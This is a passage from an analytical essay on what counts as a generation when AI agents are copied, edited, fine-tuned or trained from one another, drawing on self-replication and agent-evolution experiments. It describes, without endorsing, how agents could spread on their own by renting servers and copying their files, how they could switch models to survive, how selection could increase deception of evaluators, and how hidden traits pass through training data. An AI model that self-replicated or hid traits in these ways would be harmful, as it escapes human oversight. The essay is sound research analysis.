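Harris derives a general form of this limit from the Price equation. When offspring are identical to their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. This result is a version of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average fitness starts at 2.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the first rise is 0.09/2.1, or about 0.043. The variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it stops rising when all the remaining agents are equally fit. Here it ends at 3, the fitness of the better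 version on the first day, because exact copying can't produce a fitter version, such as one that quadruples.

How much selection can achieve in this way depends on how many versions there are at the start, and with AI models there may be quite a few. Pan's 32 models differed in whether they copied themselves when prompted. If someone gave one instance of each the same prompt and room to spread, the 11 that copied themselves, together with their copies, would soon outnumber the 21 that didn't, with no change to any model's weights. A lineage founded by a single model would have no such differences in its weights, so Hintze's conclusion holds there.

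An exact copy should therefore count as a generation, as a bacterial division without a mutation does, provided the copy can run and be copied itself. Exact copying can't supply new variants, and Hintze's argument is better read as a claim about that.

### Copying with random changes

One remedy is to have the copying program alter a few weights each time. Hintze tried this with very small models, which had 10,761 weights each, compared with billions in a model like Clerk's. When prompted, a model wrote a short program, which a fixed environment outside the model ran. The program loaded the parent's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the offspring. The offspring inherited the weights but not the text of the program, which it had to write for itself. An error in writing the program could spoil a model's own reproduction, but it did not pass to the offspring unless it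 came from the weights.

So that selection could favor some models over others, the text also contained a controller for a simple game in which blocks fall and the player must catch the narrow ones and avoid the wide ones. The player's sensors have a gap in the middle, so it can't always tell the two apart from a single reading and has to remember earlier ones. The first model handled 40 of the 80 trials correctly. Each further success raised a model's chance of becoming a parent by a fifth, as long as its program still worked.

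Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing per copy, an average of about one changed weight per offspring. At the lowest rate, the chance was 3 in a million, so about 97 per cent of copies would have been exact.

At every rate, the models that still worked improved a little and then stalled, succeeding in an average of 57 to 60 per cent of trials. The best possible controller without memory succeeds in 77.5 per cent. The share of working models also fell, faster at higher rates, and at the highest rate most populations died out. Harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them. The copying code took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so most changes that showed up in the text damaged that code rather than the controller.

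Twelve of the populations at the highest rate escaped extinction by copying their weights exactly. In nearly every working model, a stray comment mark had appeared in the line of code that altered the weights, so Python ignored the rest of the line and the program copied the weights unchanged. This change arose independently in all 12 populations. Some changes to the weights are fatal, so a parent that copies them exactly has more surviving offspring, and its descendants take over even though they can't improve any further. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which any offspring identical to its parent had a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

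This is good evidence that selection can favour exact copying over the ability to adapt, but weaker evidence about large models. The random changes affected both the controller and the copying code, and Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a replicator that avoids the problem. He plans to release his code once a journal accepts the paper, so others can't yet rerun the experiment.

His own counting also supports treating exact copies as generations. He classed a population as frozen when it had gone 20 generations without a single changed weight, a count that would have been zero if only changed copies made a generation.

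### Locked copies

Exact copying ended improvement in Hintze's experiment, but it protects improvement in Harris's model. In that model, programs design their own successors, while people decide how many descendants each program gets. If every program designs a slightly worse successor and no copies of the older ones remain, average fitness can fall towards zero.

One protection is for each program to propose a plain copy of itself some of the time. This puts a floor under long-run growth, but average fitness can still swing up and down for ever, because the copy is as free as its parent to design something worse. Harris therefore introduces a *locked* copy. It has the same fitness as its parent, but it only ever produces further locked copies of itself. (Strictly speaking it isn't an exact copy of a program that designs successors, since it no longer designs anything new.)

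He makes two assumptions. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, and there must be a ceiling, f*, on the fitness that the lineage can reach. Average fitness then converges to f*. Taking η as one in ten and f* as 3, the proof runs like this:

1. Pick a threshold a little below the ceiling, say 2.8. Sooner or later the lineage reaches a program above it, with a fitness of 2.9 for instance. Some of that program's offspring are locked, and their line grows 2.9-fold in every generation from then on.
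2. Consider everything except the locked copies with fitness above 2.8. Programs at or below the threshold grow at most 2.8-fold.
3. An unlocked program above the threshold may leave as many as three offspring, but at least a tenth of these are locked copies with its own high fitness. At most 2.7 are anything else.
4. So the locked copies above the threshold include a line that grows 2.9-fold, and the rest of the population grows at most 2.8-fold. Over 100 generations the line gains on the rest by a factor of at least 33, and eventually the locked copies above the threshold make up nearly the whole population.
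5. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 3, however close, so the average must approach 3.

Without the ceiling, a new program that outgrows every locked line so far can always appear, and most of its other offspring may be useless. In one of Harris's examples, if η is 0.1, programs with zero fitness can continue to make up nearly 90% of the population.

A locked line doesn't change from one generation to the next, but locked lines differ from one another, and selection sorts them just as it sorted versions A and B. The differences come from the unlocked programs. In an example from Harris, successive designs get steadily closer to the ceiling, and each leaves a locked line behind. Each of these lines eventually loses out to a line that branched off later from a better design.

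Locked copies also come to dominate Harris's population, much as exact copiers took over Hintze's 12, but Harris's population reaches the best attainable fitness while Hintze's stayed far below it. Part of the reason is that Harris models shares of an idealised population, which can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, so a few unlocked programs are always still searching. In a real population of 100, the last unlocked program can disappear by chance. Every later generation then consists of copies of existing designs, even if none of them is close to the maximum. To get Harris's result, a firm would have to keep some agents that can still change.

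The maximum isn't necessarily good for the firm, either. Fitness in the model is whatever gives a program more descendants, and Harris shows that if deceiving the evaluators adds to fitness, selection increases deception along with ability.

### Compressed and damaged copies

Some copies of a weight file are inexact. People often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it will run on a smaller computer. Hintze ran many of the smaller models in his study at four bits per weight. If Clerk's 16-gigabyte file uses 16 bits per weight, a four-bit version takes up about 4 gigabytes.

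Compression changes nearly all the weights slightly, and the copy's own descendants inherit the changes. But it adds little variety because it isn't random. Suppose the method rounds every weight to one decimal place. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4 in every copy, so all the compressed offspring of one parent are identical. Compressing them again in the same way changes nothing, so the lineage changes once and then copies exactly. Since many different weights round to 0.4, no descendant can recover the original from its own file. If the firm compresses every copy, the whole population shifts in a single generation, and this shift belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

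Selection can act if the firm compresses only some of the copies. The small version may file invoices slightly less well but run on cheap machines that the firm has in large numbers. If it triples each period while the full version doubles, like version A in the earlier example, it will be in the majority after six periods, even if it started with a tenth of the agents.

Random damage during copying is closer to biological mutation. A fault could flip one of the roughly 128 billion bits in Clerk's file, and the new Clerk would carry the error and pass it on to its own copies. But copying software can compare short numerical fingerprints of the two files and repeat the copy if they don't match, which removes nearly all such errors before the new agent starts.

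## Does an edited prompt, memory or scaffold start a new generation?

Edits to an agent's prompt, memory or scaffold can produce new variants, which exact copying can't. How such an edit affects the generation count depends on when it happens relative to copying.

### Three edits to Clerk

Take the rule "ask before paying any bill over £5,000", and three ways in which Clerk might come by it.

The firm may duplicate Clerk's folder, add the rule to the duplicate's prompt and start a new agent from it, while the old Clerk keeps running without the rule. The copying produces a descendant, so this counts as one generation whether or not the prompt is edited. The edit makes the descendant differ from its parent, as a mutation during DNA copying makes a daughter cell differ from its parent cell.

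Clerk may instead write the rule into its own memory on Tuesday, and the firm may copy the whole folder on Friday. Tuesday's edit supplies heritable variation but leaves only one agent, and Friday's copying produces the offspring. If Clerk had made ten edits that week, the copy would still be one generation away. Likewise, a man's child is one generation from him, however many mutations his sperm have accumulated over his life.

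Finally, Clerk may write the rule down but never pass it on, because the firm makes no copies or starts every copy with an empty memory. The edit then adds no generation and no heritable variation, but it can still affect selection. If the firm makes three extra copies of Clerk because the rule saved it from a costly mistake, Clerk's prompt and scaffold spread without the rule.

If a generation requires a second agent that can run and be copied, an edit alone never starts a new generation. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn, which are all in-place changes. People who build agents use evolutionary terms more loosely. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent can "evolve on the fly", meaning it alters its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works on a software problem.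 It is still the same agent unless someone starts another from the altered scaffold.

The firm could also duplicate the folder, edit the duplicate, start it and delete the original a second later. The disk would then look just as it would after an edit in place. In practice, editing a duplicate differs from editing in place only if the old version can still be copied. In that case, a bad edit spoils one branch. Otherwise, every later agent descends from the bad edit.

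### Selection on prompts alone

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits made during copying produce enough variation for selection to act on. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

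Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for every token the agent wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one). When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. The agents had no memory and got no feedback. Neither they nor Claude had any information about the payment rules, so no agent could plan to do well in its market.

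With these rules, an agent breaks even in the first market if it gets 80 per cent of its answers right, and in the second if it writes 100 tokens per answer. The starting populations got 37 per cent right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in each market.

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral condition that had no payments at all. The averages were:

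| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where nothing penalised mistakes. Among the 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were more often right (the correlation was 0.82), probably because the model calculates better when it writes out the steps. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" reduced both token use and accuracy. In eight of the ten token runs, every agent alive at the end descended from the same founder.

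The neutral condition measures how Claude's rewriting affects accuracy without selection. If Claude tends to make a prompt slightly more careful each time, accuracy will rise with the number of rewrites, whichever agents become parents. In the Price equation, that rise would be transmission rather than selection. In each neutral round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of prompts drawn at random from the population. Chance could still raise or lower accuracy in one population, but it shouldn't move ten populations in the same direction.

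Accuracy in the neutral runs rose by 29 points. With only ten runs the rise isn't statistically significant, but it could well reflect a bias in the rewriting. In the market with fines, final accuracy was 94 per cent, significantly higher than the neutral 67, so selection did raise accuracy, but someone who had run only this market would have credited selection with the whole 57-point rise. Final token use there was 443, not significantly more than the neutral 383, so rewriting alone could account for it. In the token market, accuracy and token use both ended far below the neutral level, so selection must have outweighed any bias towards longer answers.

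(Subtracting 67 from 94 doesn't give selection's exact share. The neutral populations had a faster turnover than those in the market with fines, so their prompts went through more rewriting.)

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues is good evidence that selection can act on a page of text while the weights stay fixed. It is weak evidence about how agents would evolve outside a laboratory, because the researchers set the rules, used one model and adjusted the set-up in a pilot. The program rewrote every prompt it copied, so each replacement was both an offspring and a new variant. Counting copies would therefore give the same number of generations as counting edits, which is unusual.

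### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and Boudry disagreed about, does the same with scaffolds. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are hopeless in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system begins with a single agent that writes software, and it keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. One iteration goes like this:

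1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. The system goes through the logs of the parent's tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the system discards it.

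Step 4 comes close to the requirement that an offspring be able to become a parent. The offspring inherits code, including the prompts, tools and working procedures in it. The model, the archive's rules and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These scores are now out of date. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) reported 56.7 per cent on SWE-bench for a system of the same design with newer models.

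Each iteration adds one agent to the tree, and its parent may be one of the earliest agents, so 80 iterations are not 80 generations. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench includes two agents that did worse than their parents, but performance recovered both times. Zhang and colleagues also tested overwriting the original instead of editing a copy. This version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one poor edit held back everything after it, and the scores were lower.

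In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that proposes new features sits outside the agents, so no agent can improve it or pass on a better one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that puts the part that does the task and the part that writes the next agent into one editable program, so the offspring inherit both. The equivalent for Clerk would be copies that also inherit the copying script.

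One of their tasks was to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. Over 100 iterations, the typical run's accuracy rose from zero to 71 per cent. Part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required form, which the first agent had failed to do. When the researchers froze the part that writes new agents, the typical run stayed at zero.

The researchers then moved evolved agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and gave each 50 attempts to produce a better agent. The evolved agents made a lot of progress, while the original agent typically made none. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that writes new agents, which had acquired features such as a lasting memory and a way to track performance in the earlier runs. So a lineage can inherit improvements in how it produces offspring. Each offspring is still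 made by copying an agent and editing the copy, and in the main experiments people still fixed the model and the way of choosing parents.

Some systems can't run without first deciding what counts as descent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that applies to a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants.

### Agents that run on someone else's model

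In all these experiments the agents called a model that they could not copy. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, from early 2026, considers what could happen if such agents began to spread by themselves. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. A few text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, including SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's character and values. Together the files total about 50 kilobytes, roughly 1/300,000 the size of Clerk's weights.

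To reproduce, such an agent would rent a server, install the public OpenClaw code on it, send over its own text files and start the copy, which would call the same company's model as its parent. Current models could do each of these steps, whereas stealing the weights of a leading model is very hard. An agent mutates whenever it adds a line to its own files. One reader of the essay expects agents to work out which changes would make them operate better and start copies with those changes, in which case the edit and the copying would happen together. Agents that are better at staying online and spreading would then become more common, within the limits of the underlying model.

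The essay describes a possible outbreak and compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses. Another reader, who was running an OpenClaw agent, found it passive and said it needed an expensive model to be useful. Both limitations make an early outbreak less likely, but they don't affect what such an agent's offspring would inherit.

The 50 kilobytes clearly pass from parent to offspring, but the model is harder to place. One reason to treat it as part of the environment is that the parent doesn't supply it. Two unrelated agents can share a model just as a parent and its copy do, so the model doesn't make offspring more like their parents than like other agents that call it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) divides the Darwin Gödel Machine in a similar way. It places the agents' code and the archive in the part of the system that can change, and lists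 model calls separately, with the test results.

However, an agent's files usually state which model to call, and the copy inherits that setting. If some agents in a population call a cheap model and others a strong one, selection can act on that heritable difference. Both points can be right, because the copy inherits the setting but not the model itself.

When the provider replaces the model, therefore, it changes the lineage's environment but doesn't add a generation. This can look like evolution if we measure behaviour. Suppose a group of Clerks file 60 per cent of invoices correctly, the provider upgrades the model overnight, and exact copies made the next day file 75 per cent correctly. In the Price equation, the 15-point gain appears in the transmission term if the trait is accuracy, but there is no change if the trait is the text of the prompt.

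Weng and colleagues made a change of this kind on purpose. To save money, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two thirds of each run on SWE-bench and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The best score from their own method rose from 20 to 71 per cent, and some of that may be due to the better model instead of anything the agents inherited. (Their comparison with the older design is still fair, because both had the same change of model.)

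A new model can also change which variants do best. In a market with fines, a prompt that makes the model write out its working earns back its cost if the model needs the written steps. If a new model calculates just as well without them, the prompt only adds cost, and selection could start to favor variants that lack it, even though no variant has been edited.

The benefits of scaffold changes seem fairly robust to a change of model. Zhang and colleagues tested their first agent and its best descendant on SWE-bench with two models that had not been used in the descendant's evolution. With o3-mini, the first agent scored 23 per cent and the descendant 33 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they scored 19 and 59.5 per cent. The descendant did better with both models, but its advantage was about four times as large with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

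If the provider withdraws the model and offers no replacement, every agent that depends on it stops, whatever its ancestry. The lineage dies out unless a person or an agent changes the setting to another model. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that this is easy to do. The change is an edit in place, and later copies inherit it. If only some agents can make the switch unaided, a withdrawal would select strongly for them.

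### When a file becomes part of the agent

Agents also produce files that nobody planned for them to have. Clerk might write a small program that turns scanned bills into text. The program starts as a by-product of Clerk's work but may later become as much a part of Clerk as the prompt is, and it would be useful to know when that happens.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) addresses a version of this problem by proposing that a new kind of individual can arise from within a lineage. The lineage generates a new component and then builds it into its own system of parents and offspring. Biologists usually explain new kinds of individual by a merger instead, as when two microbes combined to form the ancestor of all complex cells. In Rainey's route, the new component may look like a tool for a long time, so observers could miss the change.

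Rainey's test is whether there is a stable rule of transmission. A beaver's dam may outlast the beaver and benefit later generations, but he counts such things as environment because they aren't normally part of what links a parent to its own offspring. In a contrasting example from his 2023 paper, institutions ensure that children receive AI derived from their parents' devices. No AI enters the egg or sperm, but children would resemble their parents in their AI as well as their genes, and selection could act on the two together. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, stresses that Rainey does not predict this outcome.

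Rainey writes about humans combined with AI, but his test seems to extend well to an agent's own files. If the scaffold deletes Clerk's program every evening, the program is a by-product. If Clerk saves it to a shared drive that all the firm's agents use, it resembles the dam, because it outlasts Clerk and helps later agents but helps Clerk's copies no more than anyone else's. Once the copying script always includes the program, Clerk's descendants have it because Clerk had it, and different versions can compete, so the program is part of the inherited agent. The hyperagents' lasting memory meets the test, since an agent wrote it into the program that every offspring receives.

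Most such files are too minor to call a "transition". Rainey observes that when a cell duplicates a gene and the spare copy takes on a new function, the cell gains a component but remains the same kind of individual. Clerk's program is more like the spare gene. Adopting it changes what the next copy will inherit, but doesn't start a new generation.

### Passing skills sideways

Some things that arise inside an individual later spread independently of it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer, in which tumour cells move from one dog or Tasmanian devil to another and evolve as their own lineage. A useful file can leave its agent far more easily. For example, Clerk can send its program or a list of filing rules to any other agent that will save it.

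Bacteria do something similar when they pass small rings of DNA, called plasmids, to their neighbours. A neighbour may become resistant to an antibiotic and pass the resistance on when it divides, but the transfer doesn't add a cell. In an agent, a transfer is an edit in place whose content comes from elsewhere. It spreads variation, which becomes heritable if something later copies the receiver.

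Sideways transfer is easy to mistake for selection. Suppose one of 100 Clerks has the rule about large bills and sends it to the other 99. The share with the rule rises from 1 to 100 per cent without the firm copying any Clerk. If every Clerk counts as its own single offspring, they all have the same fitness, so the selection term is zero and the entire rise is transmission. Telling this apart from selection requires a record of who copied what from whom, because memory files sampled before and after would show only the rise.

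Weng and colleagues built a system around such transfers. They argue that AI agents can combine their skills "without the constraints of reproduction or lineage". In each iteration the system picks two agents from an archive, favouring those that score well and solve different tasks from the rest. It pools their records, which include the changes each has made to its code and the log of a task it failed. Each agent then uses these records to edit a copy of its own code.

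This system scored 71 per cent on SWE-bench, more than 14 points above the older design, which had the same total number of agents but no sharing. The older design's best agent lacked four useful tools that had appeared on other branches of its tree but not spread beyond them. Sharing also made repairs faster. When the researchers put a bug into one agent's code and paired it with an agent without the bug, the system fixed it in 1.4 iterations on average, while an agent on its own took five.

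Weng and colleagues report that their best agent draws on 17 ancestors and the older design's best agent on nine. The two counts measure different things. Where every agent has a single parent, nine ancestors means about nine steps of descent. The 17 include agents that contributed an idea but not the code the descendant started from, so they can't be counted as 17 generations. Weng and colleagues also describe the group, rather than the agent, as the unit that evolves. That is doubtful, because the system picks a new pair from the whole archive each time, and two agents that arose together may never be paired again.

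A rule that passes from agent to agent has its own lineage, and its copies are generations of the rule, not of Clerk. Dawkins would call the rule a replicator, with 99 new copies in the example above. It might spread because agents readily forward it, whether or not it improves their filing.

Agents can also merge, and *Personality Self-Replicators* gives this as one way they resemble ideas more than organisms. If the firm combines the files of two Clerks and starts a third from the result, the third is a new agent with two parents, one generation from each. If one Clerk absorbs the other's files and the firm then shuts the other down, the first has been edited and the second has died without offspring, although its rules remain in the first Clerk's files.

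## Is a fine-tuning run a generation?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each shift is a gradient step, and a run can have thousands. Fine-tuning can therefore produce new variants of the weights, which exact copying can't.

Whether a fine-tuning run produces a descendant depends on what happens to the original agent. If a firm trains its agent, Clerk, on last year's invoices and saves the result over Clerk's weights file, there is still only one Clerk, so the run has changed Clerk in place. If the firm instead trains a duplicate of the file and starts a second agent from it, the second agent is Clerk's offspring, even if the training was the same.

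Developers often fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes them and trains an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that the software adds to the weights when the model runs. The firm could run ten Clerks on one set of frozen weights, each with a different adapter. Like agents that share a company's model, these Clerks are separate individuals only when selection acts on what they don't share, which here is their adapters.

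### Steps, checkpoints and restarts

Gradient steps are a poor unit for counting generations. Each step overwrites the weights from the last one, and normally nobody runs an agent from the versions in between. Like the mutations in a man's sperm, gradient steps affect what a descendant inherits but add no generations.

Training software usually saves the weights at intervals, in files called checkpoints. Like the backup in the drawer, a checkpoint that nobody uses doesn't count as a generation. Suppose a run starts from a duplicate of Clerk's weights, lasts 5,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. If the firm starts one agent from the checkpoint at step 2,000 and another from the one at step 5,000, the two are siblings, each one generation from Clerk, even though the second has had all of the first one's training plus 3,000 more steps.

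Suppose the firm stops at step 2,000, puts the new agent to work, and a month later trains a copy of that agent for another 3,000 steps. With the same examples in the same order, the final weights could be identical to those from the uninterrupted run, but they would be two generations from Clerk instead of one. You therefore can't tell from a weights file how many generations produced it. The difference still matters for selection, because the firm could have judged the agent during its month at work and decided not to copy it.

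### Training a child from a text

Training can also build an offspring from nothing but a text. Hintze made very small models that reproduce in this way:

1. The parent, prompted with a fixed phrase, writes out a text.
2. A fixed environment runs the text as a program, which creates a new model with random weights and trains it.
3. The training material is the text itself, so the new model learns to write it out.
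4. The environment prompts the new model with the same phrase, and the cycle repeats.

The text is both the instructions for building the child and what the child learns to pass on. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself to use in these two ways. Mutations arise during writing because a language model picks each character at random from learned probabilities and occasionally picks a wrong one. The error then becomes part of the next model's instructions and of what that model learns.

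In the simplest version, the text had 1,791 characters and the training took up to 5,000 gradient steps. All those steps are part of the child's development. Each run produces one child, which is one generation after its parent even though it inherits none of its parent's weights.

Hintze followed this version for three generations of 20 offspring each. In these, 14, 15 and 14 offspring respectively were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. To find out whether harmless errors are inherited, he added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores. One working mutant had a garbled word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

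He then tested selection on a population of 100 models, starting from a deliberately poor copier whose offspring were exact copies only about 5.5 per cent of the time. Each model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, which had to cover its own training and one trillion for each offspring. The ancestor's training used 15.6 trillion, leaving enough for 24 offspring. The environment pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models at random, so a model could increase its share of the population only by training with fewer operations or by making more working copies.

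Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. The population nearly died out early on, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in the first three generations after the ancestors. Two mutations account for the recovery, and all 88 working models in the last generation carried both. Each mutation deleted a line break, which disabled two of the lines that set the size of the model and the details of its training. Of the ancestor's 24 offspring, 2 were exact copies, compared with 12 of 21 for a descendant with one of the mutations and 21 of 25 for a descendant with both.

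Retraining also avoided the problem that stalled the populations with randomly changed weights. In another lineage, the text again contained a controller for the falling-block game, but the parent's program trained each child to be unsure only of the controller's letters. Most new variation therefore occurred in the controller rather than the copying code. The controller was perfect after 107 rounds of selection. Parts of a text that weren't under selection slowly decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that didn't affect its success, and after 300 rounds it could answer questions about only 84 of them.

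### Offspring that cannot reproduce

In an earlier experiment with the same poor copier, Hintze gave models a better chance of becoming parents if their training took less computing. In generation 17, a mutant that had lost its settings, and so had hardly trained, was selected in 99 of the 100 parent draws. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

This sterile mutant was the fittest model in the experiment by its share of the next batch, but its fitness was zero by Hintze's definition, which counts only offspring that could themselves reproduce. This is good support for requiring that an offspring be able to become a parent. Everyday usage is looser, since we call a mule its mother's foal even though it normally can't breed. But a mule contributes nothing to later generations of horses, so a count meant to track evolution can leave it out.

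The same mistake would be easy to make with larger agents. A firm might require each Clerk to train its own successor but choose parents by how fast they file. Heavy fine-tuning on invoices might make one Clerk very fast but leave it unable to operate the training software. That Clerk would win most of the places in the next round, and its line would end there. If the firm ran the training software itself, the same Clerk could be a good parent, so whether an agent is sterile depends partly on how much help its lineage normally gets.

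### Teaching a child what its parent knows

Hintze's small models had learned little beyond their own text. A useful language model has learned far more than it could write into a set of instructions, so its child would have to learn from it in some other way. To try this, Hintze first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a public model with 0.6 billion weights, to write out its reproduction instructions. This parent then generated a large body of text. A new model of the same design, starting from random weights, learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token and occasionally trained on the instructions as well.

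He used one long run and branched it at points from 25 million to 2 billion tokens. Each branch got a short finishing phase and became a child. The run produced siblings that differed in how much teaching they had received, like the two agents started from Clerk's checkpoints.

The children learned the instructions long before they learned most of what their parent knew. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the instructions they wrote out worked, and many were exact copies. At 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. (If guessing scores 25 per cent and the parent scores 55, a child that recovers a third of the margin scores 35.) More teaching might not close the gap, because the curve that fits best levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's margin. But a straight line fits about as well, so we can't tell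 from these data whether the child's progress would level off.

This run produced offspring by the definition used here. One child also wrote out instructions that were used to train a grandchild, although Hintze measured only the children's knowledge. But the child inherited two things with very different accuracy, and the loss would make selection harder. By the Price equation, if every child keeps a third of its parent's margin, the parents' average margin, weighted by number of offspring, must be three times the population's mean just to prevent decline. Hintze expects every further generation to lose more. Each child of 2 billion tokens also took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, so a population large enough for strong selection would be expensive.

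### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that doesn't appear to contain it. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in 2025. A "teacher" model with a trait such as a stated preference for cats generates sequences of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

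The teacher's trait may exist only in its prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues got the effect from both prompted and fine-tuned teachers. With a prompted teacher, something in the teacher's prompt ends up in the student's weights. If the firm trained a new Clerk on an old Clerk's output and threw away the old prompt, the new Clerk might still inherit traces of that prompt.

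Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect on number sequences requires a teacher and student that share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defended this condition in August, arguing that the two models need the same internal structures for the student to trace a pattern in the numbers back to the same trait. The condition now looks too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models whose histories differed in known ways. They compared each student with controls that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

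| What teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but without it the effect is usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also found that checkpoints from the same training run differ in how well they transmit a preference and how well they acquire one, and that some are good at one but poor at the other.

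How the student is trained also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest in medium-sized adapters and vanished under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this, finding that the smallest adapters picked up the most when the learning rate was tuned separately for each adapter. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning can transmit a trait given far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed this in a small model. The effect is therefore not limited to adapters, although a developer who fine-tunes all the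 weights on a modest amount of data may never see it.

An inherited preference may also stay hidden. Nief and colleagues used a standard prompt to train one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student named wolves 50 per cent of the time with that prompt but 13 per cent of the time with an empty one, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. Inheritance can also be inexact because a student sometimes gains more of a related trait than of the teacher's own, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

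Most of this evidence concerns trivial preferences, such as favourite animals, so it doesn't show that complicated skills or goals pass on as easily. It does show that a record of which weights file a model started from can omit one of its sources. The student gets most of its abilities from its starting model but its preference for cats from the teacher. If the training makes a new agent, the teacher is the relevant parent for selection on that preference. If the training alters an agent already at work, the preference has passed between existing agents, like a plasmid between bacteria.

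### Copying the weights and training the copy

Hintze did not test a way of reproducing in which the weights are copied and the copy is then fine-tuned on a collection of training text that it inherits with small changes. This would avoid training a model from scratch and, unlike plain copying, would produce new variants. He calls it "Lamarckian self-modification" because the lineage would inherit what it acquires. A grandchild would start from weights that its parent's training had already changed, whereas each generation of his retrained models starts again from random weights.

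He concludes that such a lineage would not be evolving in the Darwinian sense. That seems too strong. Lewontin's conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so a population of these models could meet them. Training would make the new variation less random, but selection could still act on it.

Such a lineage would inherit through both its weights and its training text, and the two could pass on different traits. Suppose one of Clerk's 500 training examples shows printer's bills filed in the wrong place. Clerk's child trains on it, and the firm then deletes the example before making a grandchild. The grandchild's text no longer contains the mistake, but its weights come from a parent that learned it. Comparing only the texts would suggest that the mistake was gone from the lineage.

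Parts of the scheme already exist. Hintze cites, for example, models that write their own fine-tuning data and update their weights on it, but he knows of no system in which models inherit, vary and compete over a collection of training text.

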